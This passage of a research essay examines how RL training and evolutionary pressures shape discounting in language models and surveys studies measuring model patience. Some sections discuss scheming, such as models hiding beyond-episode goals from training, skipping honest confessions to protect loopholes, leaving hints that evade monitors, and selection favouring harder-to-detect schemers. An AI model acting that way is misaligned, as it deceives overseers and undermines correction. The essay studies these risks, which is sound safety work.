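Other developers also try to keep long responses. RollPacker moves prompts that produce long responses to separate rounds instead of dropping them. *DORA* calls the learning signals from long responses indispensable and criticises existing asynchronous methods for adding either extra computation or sampling bias. According to *Seer* (2025), many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it is more stable. Quick responses therefore have an advantage mainly in systems that handle long ones poorly. Even there, the direct effect is on length, and these engineering papers don't examine whether it also changes learned discounting.

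### Competition between agents

When rivals may take a reward first, waiting risks losing it, which should make agents less patient. Threats can also make agents less patient, even when waiting is safe. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a game between Farmers and Sheriffs.

Everyone starts a round with one bushel of wheat. Farmers can plant some of it and harvest more in the next period. Some Farmers meet a Sheriff, who sees how patient the Farmer is, then spends wheat on the means of punishment and demands part of the harvest. If the Farmer refuses to pay, the punishment comes one period after the payment was due. Selection favours whoever ends up with the most wheat in total, with no discount for time.

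A Farmer who gives the next period a weight of δ will pay up to δ times the damage that the Sheriff threatens. Impatient Farmers are therefore hard to threaten, and a Sheriff who knows this invests less and demands less. But they also plant too little. To put numbers on the trade-off, let planting k bushels yield √k, let a Sheriff who spends k be able to destroy 1.5√k, and let each meeting add one bushel to the Farmer's harvest:

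| | Patient Farmer (δ = 1) | Impatient Farmer (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff's demand | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| Total wheat after meeting a Sheriff | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| Total wheat without meeting one | 1.25 | 1.19 |

The impatient Farmer does better overall if more than about 7% of rounds involve a Sheriff. If one round in five involves a Sheriff, the most successful Farmers have a δ of about 0.53.

Selection makes Sheriffs, by contrast, fully patient, because patient Sheriffs invest more in threats and collect more wheat. The population as a whole would be better off if Farmers were patient and Sheriffs impatient, because Farmers would then plant more and Sheriffs would waste nothing on punishment.

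The result depends on Sheriffs being able to see how patient a Farmer is. Levine and colleagues prove that impatient types can't survive otherwise, because a patient Farmer who faces the same demands as everyone else makes the choices that bring in the most wheat. They suggest that a Sheriff might instead judge a Farmer by how the Farmer's parent behaved.

This condition matters even more in gradient training. An update compares attempts by the same agent, usually against the same opponent. If the opponent makes the same threat every time, the agent scores worse on attempts where it refuses, so training favours giving in. An opponent that trains alongside the agent may eventually learn that its threats don't work, but this helps all later attempts equally, so it doesn't reinforce refusal. Impatience has an advantage only if the opponent adjusts its threats to each attempt, for example after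 watching the agent's early moves. Developers who train agents to negotiate could create that situation, but so far only game theory supports the prediction.

### The predictions side by side

The evidence is strongest for gamma, but it is mostly about how long models work. In the table, "inference" marks a prediction that follows from the calculations or from biology but that the experiments above don't test in trained models.

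| Feature of training | Predicted effect on learned discounting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Many close calls about time | Pulls d towards the true survival rate | Inference |
| Only easy or uniform trade-offs | Leaves a wide range of d untouched | Inference |
| Gamma below 1 | Steeper | Good for shorter work, some for giving up early; inference for other choices |
| Random endings | Steeper, if acting sooner reduces the risk | Inference |
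| Known step limit | Steeper only near the limit | Inference |
| Penalty per step | Steeper, especially for small rewards | Researchers warn of early stopping; the effect of reward size is inference |
| Long tasks that repay investment and have tempting shortcuts | Shallower, up to about the length of the tasks | Indirect, from experiments with gamma; otherwise inference |
| Early resources that multiply | Steeper for resources, shallower for finishing | Inference from models of growth |
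| Hidden differences in hazard | Steep at short delays, shallow at long ones | Proven to earn the most reward; that networks learn it is inference |
| Visible differences in hazard | A separate rate for each setting | Inference |
| Noisy later rewards | None with plain averaging, either direction with GRPO's scaling | Inference |
| Rewards that spoil before collection | Steeper | Inference |
| Discarding or restarting slow responses | Steeper | Engineers describe the bias in length; the effect on discounting is inference |
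| Opponents who threaten and can see patience | Steeper for those they threaten, shallower for those who threaten | Game theory; inference for trained agents |

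## Does training shape concern for what happens after the episode?

Training can reward a model only for what happens before the episode ends. But a model has a reason to behave strategically in training only if it cares about what happens afterwards. Biologists have studied a similar period, the part of an animal's life after it stops breeding.

### Life after the last birth

A mutation that kills newborns costs them all their future offspring, while one that kills animals past breeding age costs them none. In 1966, the biologist William Hamilton turned this into a formula. Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, write the strength of selection on survival at age x as

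s(x) = the sum of exp(−ry) × l(y) × m(y) over all ages y after x.

Here r is the population growth rate, l(y) is the chance of living to age y, and m(y) is the number of young an animal has at that age. So s(x) is the share of an animal's births, discounted for growth and mortality, that comes after age x. It is 1 until breeding starts, falls through the breeding years and is 0 after the last birth.

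The early breeders have two-thirds of their discounted births at age one and one-third at age two. A 1% cut in the survival of newborns lowers the population's growth factor by 0.75%. The same cut among one-year-olds lowers it by 0.25%, and a cut among two-year-olds has no effect because they have finished breeding. In *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, Hamilton (1966) argued that for any conceivable organism, an effect on mortality matters at least as much when it comes earlier.

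Two processes shape traits that appear only when selection is this weak. Harmful mutations can spread by chance because selection is too weak to remove them. Genes that help young animals can spread despite harming old ones, which makes the late trait a side effect of the early one. Rose and colleagues use the same idea to explain why death rates among very old flies stop rising. Selection at those ages is too weak to make death rates differ from one age to the next.

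Deaths do not surge soon after women stop bearing children at around 50, as a model that counts only women's births predicts. Tuljapurkar, Puleston and Gurven (2007), in *Why Men Matter*, note that 31% of people in hunter-gatherer populations live past 55. They point out that older men still father children with younger women, so selection continues to remove mutations that would kill either sex at those ages.

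Help for relatives has a similar effect. *The importance of elders* (Davison and Gurven, 2022) models a hunter-gatherer population in which people over 50 make up 11% of the population but provide almost a quarter of food sharing's contribution to population growth. This help counts for more if the recipients are close relatives and the group cooperates reliably. *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population* (Roper, Green and colleagues, 2023) derives a general version in which selection on survival can continue after the last birth and falls to zero only when an animal has finished both breeding and helping its kin.

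### Where the reward stops

The end of an episode resembles the point in an animal's life when it can no longer breed or help its kin. Selection on the animal's survival weakens gradually over its breeding years, but training with a discount factor (gamma) of 1 gives outcomes full weight until the last step of the episode and none after it.

The parallel is imperfect because a gene that acts only in old age does nothing in a young animal, whereas a model's concern for later outcomes exists during the episode and can change what the model does there. Let w be the weight that a model gives to an outcome after the episode. Suppose it can give up something it values at a now to get something worth b later, and does so with probability

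p = σ(B × (wb − a)),

where σ and B are the sigmoid and the consistency of choice from the last section. If taking this option changes the episode's reward by Δ, the average reward changes with w at the rate

p(1 − p) × B × b × Δ.

Training therefore lowers w, the weight the model gives to what happens after the episode, if that concern reduces reward during the episode, and raises w if it improves performance during the episode. If the model never faces a choice that this concern would affect, or if the choice doesn't affect the episode's reward, training neither lowers nor raises w.

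When training does push w down, the push can fade early, as it can for d. Training on small gains from waiting can therefore leave a model with enough concern for the future to wait for large ones. Suppose the mining model can leave 1 point's worth of ore in the ground, where it will be worth 2 points in the next episode. With B at 10 and w at 0.5, the model leaves the ore half the time. By the time w has fallen to 0.2, it leaves the ore only 0.25% of the time, and the push on w is about a hundredth as strong. But if this model later gets the chance to turn 1 point into 10 by waiting, it will almost always wait.

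A discount function fitted only inside the episode has a similar gap. These four functions lead to nearly the same choices in a safe episode of 100 steps:

| Discount function | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps | Weight at 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight until the episode ends, then none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, 0.999 per step | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.001 per step | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
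| No discounting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Within the episode, they disagree only when the later reward is less than about 11% larger. A thousand steps out, they range from no concern to full concern.

### Two sources of beyond-episode goals

Carlsmith distinguishes between beyond-episode goals that arise independently of strategic behaviour in training and those that arise because they lead to it.

In an example of the first kind, a model develops the goal of getting as many gold coins as possible over all time. It learns only later that it is in training and that it can protect this goal by scoring well.

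If training doesn't select for how a model values outcomes after the episode, the model extrapolates from how it learned to discount within the episode. Traits in old age can similarly be side effects of genes that help the young. A model that learned steep discounting might apply it after the episode too and give distant rewards almost no weight. One that learned to be patient might stay patient, but it might also have learned to stop valuing outcomes once the task is finished.

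Carlsmith's main reason to expect goals that extend beyond the episode is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes for a mathematics problem may still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. But it will score badly if it spends those minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century. Developers can use this by offering a coin-collecting model a choice between fewer coins now and more after the episode, and training against the second choice. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, since afterwards it may take the coins now to protect its goal.

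The units a model would use for a time limit are also unclear. Yang and colleagues point out that the length of a language model's episode isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on when the model ends its response. Carlsmith adds that a model may measure time in tokens or clicks instead of hours. A limit of 100 clicks could cover several days if the user keeps leaving the computer. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely.

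In the second kind of case, training lengthens a goal's horizon because a longer horizon makes the model behave strategically and score better. Take the stamp collector that wants only blue stamps. Suppose collecting every colour means giving up one blue stamp today but protects its preference, which will bring it 20 blue stamps later. It should collect every colour if w is above 0.05. Doing so raises its reward, so Δ is positive and training increases w.

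But if w starts at zero and B is 10, the push is about 5,500 times weaker than at w = 0.05. Carlsmith raises this difficulty in general terms. Gradient descent follows small improvements, but a slightly longer horizon may not make a model strategic at all. The model might need new planning habits as well as a new goal. Carlsmith doesn't rule the process out, because people are bad at judging what many small steps can achieve, as when they doubted that eyes could evolve.

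If it did happen, training would directly shape the discount function beyond the episode. It would raise w until the model reliably complied, then put little pressure on w to rise further. Carlsmith notes that this process would favour whatever goals made the model strategic, even if they were rare.

### What longer episodes change

If episodes lasted 1,000 steps instead of 100, training could easily distinguish the four functions in the table at 1,000 steps, but their weights at 10,000 steps would still be mostly extrapolation. Carlsmith similarly argues that training on month-long episodes can reward a model for considering next week, but no training process on Earth can reward it for caring about distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

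Carlsmith still expects longer episodes to make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model that has practised predicting consequences a month ahead has more of the habits and knowledge that a long-term goal requires.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that reinforcement learning might run over "a week or a month at most". By default, Shah expects models to learn to seek reward within that period. A model would need a much longer horizon to want to take over the world, and Shah thinks it is plausible that short-term training would produce one, but does not expect this by default. Shah's prediction assumes that a model stops caring about outcomes roughly when the reward ends. Discount functions that continue past the end of an episode fit short episodes almost as well, so the prediction also depends on how models extrapolate.

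Developers can also reward long-term concern within short episodes. They might score a business decision by how much they expect it to raise next year's profits. This rewards actions aimed at those profits, so training can favour a model that cares about them, but it may instead produce a model that cares only about the score. Carlsmith also warns that predictions are a less precise signal than real outcomes. A judge may be unable to tell a model that wants to make profits honestly from one that would make them by harming others.

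### When episodes affect each other

The disadvantages of a goal that extends beyond the episode are easiest to trace in models whose goal is reward itself. A 2026 analysis compares models that seek reward only in the current episode with models that seek it for every copy of themselves. The two kinds behave alike if nothing done in one episode can affect another.

Interactions between episodes change this. Some developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode, if it cheated on a task. A model that wants reward across episodes may keep quiet so that its developers won't fix the loophole, but it then loses the reward for an honest confession. If several copies work on one program and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that stops to help another scores lower. A model might also leave hints for later episodes, which takes time and may bring a penalty if a monitor notices.

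Training can reduce these losses by narrowing the model's goal to the current episode. This may take only a small change, because both kinds of model already pursue reward and differ mainly in whose reward they pursue. But a model that understands training may instead learn to hide its wider goal, giving up some reward it could get for other copies now so that it can pursue more later.

The analysis gives tentative credences for reward-seeking models in the near future: 55% that they will care only about the current episode, 25% that they will care about later episodes and protect that goal, and 20% that they will care about later episodes without protecting it. The 55% is the largest partly because near-future models probably won't be good at protecting their goals and partly because some interaction between episodes seems likely. These figures are one analysis's judgements and don't cover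 how likely a model is to seek reward in the first place.

### Relatives, copies and outer loops

Natural selection can favour sacrifices for others. Hamilton (1964) explained that a gene that makes parents care for their young can spread because each offspring has a one-in-two chance of carrying it. Rogers used the same probability to derive a mother's discount rate. Copies of a model with the same weights are even more closely related, since anything one copy carries is certain to be in the others.

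But shared weights alone don't make training favour copies that help each other. An animal that helps its sister breed spreads the helping gene through the sister's offspring. When one copy of a model helps another score well, however, the update reinforces what the recipient did, and it reinforces the helping only if the two copies share a reward.

Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Always giving earns far more in the long run. But yesterday's gift arrives whatever today's agent does, so taking the point always scores 1 higher that day. If each day is a separate episode, an ordinary policy gradient should train the agent to take the point. In 2020 experiments, Krueger and colleagues found that simple agents did learn this.

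In the same experiments, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes learned to cooperate even though it ignored rewards from later days. An agent that usually gives also usually receives, so its average reward on the days when it gives can look high. With certain settings, agents ended up cooperating on almost 90% of days. The algorithm can therefore matter as much as where the developers draw the boundary between episodes.

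An outer loop, a second process that selects among whole models, can reward patience more directly. Suppose a hundred such agents run for fifty days, and the software then replaces the worse half with copies of the better half. An agent that always gives has earned 490 points and one that always keeps has earned 50, so the copying favours the givers. Between rounds, each daily update still pushes every agent towards keeping its point. Krueger and colleagues found that one form of this population-based training selected for cooperation. But Carlsmith expects outer loops to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases. A round of copying also carries little information, since it records only which half did better.

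Developers can also extend credit across attempts within ordinary training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, a method that trains a model on successive attempts at the same task and gives early attempts credit for later success. Suppose that a model can either guess, with a 30% chance of success each time, or spend its first attempt exploring and then succeed 80% of the time, and that the series ends at the first success. Exploring earns no reward if the model is trained on single attempts. With two attempts, exploring is the better choice if the discount factor between them is above about 0.51. The whole series is one longer episode, because the later reward updates the earlier behaviour.

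Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, whether they come from part of a transcript or from several. If many copies of an AI share one reward for a joint project, an action that helps another copy can be rewarded within the episode.

Developers create an outer loop of selection when they test several models and release the one that looks safest. In one test, developers honestly offer a model control over its own reward in a sealed environment. A model that cares only about current reward should accept if it believes the offer is real, but one that wants influence after release has a reason to refuse. Redwood Research warns that discarding models that visibly seek reward could therefore favour more patient ones that are harder to detect.

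Carlsmith considers selection between models weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. That seems right if gradient training also affects how far ahead the model cares. If it doesn't, even a few rounds of choosing between models could be the main selection on patience, just as a woman's help for her grandchildren can matter most to selection once she has stopped having children.

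### If pretraining sets the horizon

Abilities in animals tend to decay when nothing selects for them, because most mutations that affect them make them worse. Gradient training has no steady supply of random mutations, so if a model picked up concern for the future in pretraining, that concern could survive a great deal of reinforcement learning as long as it barely affects reward.

Redwood Research suggests that strategic reasoning might degrade if the model never uses it in training. For example, a schemer needs a way to check whether cooperating still serves its goal, and in training the answer may always be yes. The check would disappear only if something eroded it, such as a penalty on large parameters or updates that reuse the same part of the network.

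Pretraining could lengthen or shorten the horizon, because people write about their grandchildren and the distant future but also about what they want for dinner. They usually refer to an AI model by a single name, however many copies are running. A model that learned to think of itself as a single entity might count later episodes as part of its own future.

Simplicity is another reason to expect long horizons. "Collect stamps" is a shorter description of a goal than "collect stamps until midnight", so training may produce it more easily. But a goal can be short-term without a deadline. For example, the goal of giving an honest answer may not involve anything that happens after the answer. Carlsmith also doubts that "five minutes" is much simpler than "a month", so simplicity may favour goals with no time limit, but not longer limits over shorter ones.

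Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs any advantage from a simpler goal. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for an advanced, goal-directed model that understands its situation and gets standard training on varied, long tasks. He suggests training on shorter tasks as one way to reduce the risk. This should help if models extend planning habits they learned within the episode, but much less if their concern for the distant future comes from pretraining.

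## What time preferences do trained language models show?

Researchers have mostly measured a model's patience by asking it to choose between money now and more money later, as psychologists do with people. The results vary widely between studies, and no study has measured the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

### Money now or more money later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the model's choices to find the later sum that the model valued the same as $1,000 now. Dividing $1,000 by that sum gives the weight of money at that delay.

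They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic discount function to these weights. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit also got better as models got larger, while the exponential fit got worse. But they left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so this trend doesn't cover those models.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the discount curve alone. A hyperbolic curve whose discount rate starts at 10% per month gives a reward five years away a weight of only 14%, while a constant rate of 6% per year gives it 74%.

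*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured discount rates more precisely, in sixteen models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose for a user between $100 now and a slightly larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers repeated every question twenty times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions. They found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. For example, a model that chooses $106 in a year over $100 now, but would not choose $105, has a rate of 5% to 6%.

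The overall rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choices usually came close to a single cut-off, especially in newer models. When Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate the user wanted, fifteen of them chose correctly at least 94% of the time (they didn't run this check on the sixteenth, Gemini 1.5 Pro). So the models could do the arithmetic. These are the annual rates for five of them at each delay:

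| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Nine of the sixteen models had their highest discount rate at one month, which resembles hyperbolic discounting, though GPT-4o's rates fall too quickly to fit a hyperbola. A hyperbola averaging 12.7% over the first month would still average 12.0% over a year and 9.9% over five years.

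Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may expect waiting to have a fixed cost. This fits GPT-4o quite well. A model that discounted at a constant 5.7% per year and required an extra 60 cents for waiting at all would show apparent rates of 12.8%, 6.9%, 6.3% and 5.8%. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month. Its explanation mentioned the mental load of tracking a future payment and the risk that the payer might default or the user forget to claim the money.

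As with a penalty per step, raising the stakes would help separate the two explanations. Mazeika and colleagues used $1,000. A cost of 60 cents is negligible next to that, so it can't explain the hyperbola they found.

The newest models with a published discount rate appear to be those from November 2025.

### Answers that don't form a discount curve

Smaller models often fail to respond to delays sensibly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, including several that reason before they answer. The sooner sums ranged from $6 to $80 and the later ones from $7 to $85, with delays of one week to six months. In some questions, both payments lay in the future. The researchers modelled the chance of choosing the later sum as

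P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium),

where σ is the sigmoid and the premium is the percentage by which the later sum is larger. For any normal discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium.

Most of the models didn't show this pattern. The fitted premium for Qwen3-4B fell as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required more for longer waits, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. Switching its reasoning on or off changed how much it required.

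The questions were also poorly suited to measuring patient models. In one set, the later sum was always at least 17% larger and came at most six weeks after the sooner one. Even at a discount rate of 11% per year, a six-week wait requires only about 1.3% more money, so a model with the rates in *EconEvals* should have waited every time. When every choice is that easy for a model, mistakes and quirks of wording can determine the fitted slope.

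*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked twelve models about sums of around 20 cents. Each model saw a list of eight choices and had to reply with only the number of the first choice where it would wait. The researchers converted this number into a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

The researchers repeated the test after telling the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, changed their choices by close to the largest possible amount. Some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o's answers were so scattered that the researchers compared it to a random number generator.

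DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also chose more patiently when told to act as a finance minister and less patiently when told they were living through a disaster. Telling models they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made little difference.

### Looking for time preference inside a model

We can't tell from a model's answers alone what produces them. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, searched another version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the internal parts that produce its choices between short-term and long-term options. The model processes text in 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35.

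They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The best probe, at layer 26, distinguished short-term from long-term with 99.2% accuracy. Because a probe can detect information that the model never uses, they also used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. The component with the largest effect was in layer 24, and other important ones were in layers 21, 31 and 35.

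The model's internal activity arranges time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. It cleanly separates choosing the short-term option from choosing the long-term one only at the markers between the user's message and the model's answer.

The team then tried to change the model's choices by adding a "long-term" direction to its activations as it ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and adding the opposite direction made short-term answers more likely. The model's free-form writing also shifted from dealing with urgent problems to making strategic plans, but its quality fell when the direction was added more strongly.

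These interventions show that the model has an internal signal about short and long horizons that affects its choices. The signal may not be a discount rate, since a general idea of "long-term" could have the same effect without determining how much extra money would make a month's wait worthwhile. The same layers carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. The experiments don't show whether the signal came from pretraining or from later training.

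The same model also did badly on a simple test with deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered thirty models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the Qwen model chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on which option was presented first. Only leading commercial models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, got at least 95% right, and the smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away. Researchers should check that a model can use dates before inferring a discount rate from its answers.

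### Why the results differ

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a standard 27-question test of human discounting, which fits a hyperbola with delays in days. The models' values of k were between a third and an eighth of the 0.013 found in a human comparison group. These models were therefore more patient than people, but still much less patient than the models in *EconEvals*. This is how much extra each would want to wait a month for $100:

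| Who chooses | Test | Extra money wanted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 questions | $39 |
| Language models in the same comparison | 27 questions | $5 to $13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | *EconEvals* | $2.09 |
| GPT-4o | *EconEvals* | $1.06 |
| GPT-5 | *EconEvals* | $0.45 |

This table covers different models, so it can't separate the effect of the test from the effect of the model. But Fish and colleagues found fairly consistent choices in the same version of GPT-4o that gave Mazyaki and colleagues scattered answers, so that difference must come from the tests.

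One likely cause is how the models had to answer. Fish and colleagues asked them to explain their reasoning, while Mazyaki and colleagues allowed only a number. GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers, so it had to find its switching point in a list of eight choices without writing out any steps. Reasoning doesn't always make models more patient, though. In the 27-question test, it made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

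The range of offers matters too. Someone who is indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks has a discount rate of about 67% per year, so a test built from such choices can't distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 12%. The study that found a hyperbolic discount curve for GPT-4o may have a similar problem. If GPT-4o had the same rates there as in *EconEvals*, it would switch to the later sum somewhere between 1.01 and 1.35 times the immediate one, a small part of the study's range of 0.5 to 30.

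The tests also differ in whose money is at stake. Fish and colleagues asked models to choose for a user, who may have bills to pay. In their standard question, Mazeika and colleagues asked the model which of two states of the world it would itself prefer, and it isn't obvious what a model would do with $1,000. No study seems to have tested the same model on the same offers both ways, though this would be cheap to do.

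Small changes to a prompt may matter less. Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 different names and tested six models with each. Differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variation in discount rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. But changing a name alters the prompt much less than asking the model to choose for itself.

### Are the models copying people?

The simplest explanation for these answers is that models learned them from human writing. That writing describes many impatient decisions, but it also includes finance textbooks and psychology papers that describe hyperbolic discounting and reprint the questionnaires. A model could therefore produce a hyperbolic curve even if its training did not select for one.

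Some of the findings fit this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences in general, and they suspect this is because the models' pretraining data overlap. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini chose patiently when told to act as an AI, perhaps because people often describe AI as coolly rational. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices differed depending on whether the user's name was male or female, in the same direction as a gender difference found in a worldwide survey of people's preferences.

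The rates in *EconEvals* also look like ordinary interest rates. Someone who can earn 5% a year should ask for at least $105 in a year in place of $100 now, even if they are perfectly patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made such a comparison when it described 5% in a month as a very high annual rate. Such advice reflects what money can earn, much as the woodpecker's departure from a tree reflected what it could find elsewhere.

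These answers are also weak evidence of how a model treats delays within a task. Suppose that training left a model with a discount of 0.001% per token, which would take about 10% off a reward 10,000 tokens away. If the model wrote 50 tokens per second and applied the same discount to clock time, a reward would lose half its value in 23 minutes, and the model would choose $1 today over a million dollars tomorrow. No model in these studies behaves like that, but a model could still have such a discount within its tasks and answer questions about money based on what it has read.

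Two benchmarks come closer to measuring patience within a task. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adapt the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each step, the model either takes the smaller reward or keeps waiting for the larger one. The researchers estimate the hazard rate of giving up at each step, which can reveal preference reversals that a single question can't. But a model has probably also read about the marshmallow test and may know that waiting is supposed to be the better choice.

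### A controlled test

The evolutionary models predict that danger in training makes a language model less patient. None of these measurements tests that, because the language models differ in many other ways and their developers rarely publish how often training episodes ended early. A proper test would train copies of one model that differ only in how much danger they face, then remove the danger and measure how they discount future rewards in new tasks.

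For example, researchers could train the copies on a game of up to twenty steps. Each game makes a single offer: 1 point now or a larger reward, of up to 4 points, after as many as ten steps. Gamma is 1, and all copies see the same range of offers. These are the groups:

| Group | Chance that the game ends, per step | What an early end costs | Smallest reward worth a ten-step wait |
|---|---|---|---|
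| Safe | 0% | Nothing | Just over 1 |
| Mild danger | 2% | Rewards still to come | 1.22 |
| High danger | 10% | Rewards still to come | 2.87 |
| Control | 10% | All points, including those already collected | Just over 1 |

The control group is needed because a hazard also shortens games, which gives copies in dangerous games less practice at waiting. Games in the control group end early as often as those in the high-danger group, but waiting is still the better strategy, as it was in the version of the mining game where an early end wiped out the whole score. Only about 12% of the control group's games reach the end, so its copies would need longer training. If they learn to wait and the high-danger copies don't, short games alone can't explain the difference.

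After training, the researchers would stop updating the models, take away the hazard, and both tell and show the copies that games no longer end early. They would then test every copy on tasks that are less and less like the game:

1. the same game without the hazard
2. a game with the same structure but a different story, such as growing crops
3. a programming job with a quick fix that earns part of the reward and a slower solution that earns all of it
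4. a marshmallow-style test, with sums and wording that the model is unlikely to have read
5. the money questions, both for a user and for the model itself
6. choices in which the larger reward arrives after the episode ends

The difference between the groups is more useful than any single copy's discount rate, because all the copies started with the same pretraining, so imitation of human writing can't explain a consistent difference. If training sets a general discount rate, the high-danger copies should be the least patient and the safe ones the most patient, even in tasks they have never seen. If the groups differ only in the original game, training has taught them a habit for that game. A difference in the last task would matter most for scheming, because it would mean that hazards within episodes also change how much a model cares about what happens after the episode ends.

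The researchers should also ask each copy how long it expects a game to last, and repeat the tests after many safe games. This would help separate a lasting preference from a belief that games end early.

Each group needs several copies because identical training runs can diverge by chance. Asking one copy from each group thousands of questions would measure those copies precisely, but it wouldn't show that the hazard caused the difference between them.

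Another group of copies could test the shape of discounting. Their hazard would average 10% per step but vary from game to game, following the distribution that produces hyperbolic discounting in Sozou's model. These copies should discount long delays less steeply than copies that always faced a 10% hazard.

The test would also work with small agents trained from scratch. They haven't read any text, so any discounting must come from their training, and researchers could train hundreds of copies. But small agents often can't play an unfamiliar game at all. Language models can, so if the small agents' impatience didn't carry over to new tasks, that would be little evidence about language models.

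No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind, even with small agents. The closest is the Pathworld experiment by Fedus and colleagues, who did the reverse. They built in the discounting and added the danger only after training. They describe discounting as a way to prepare an agent for risks it never met in training.
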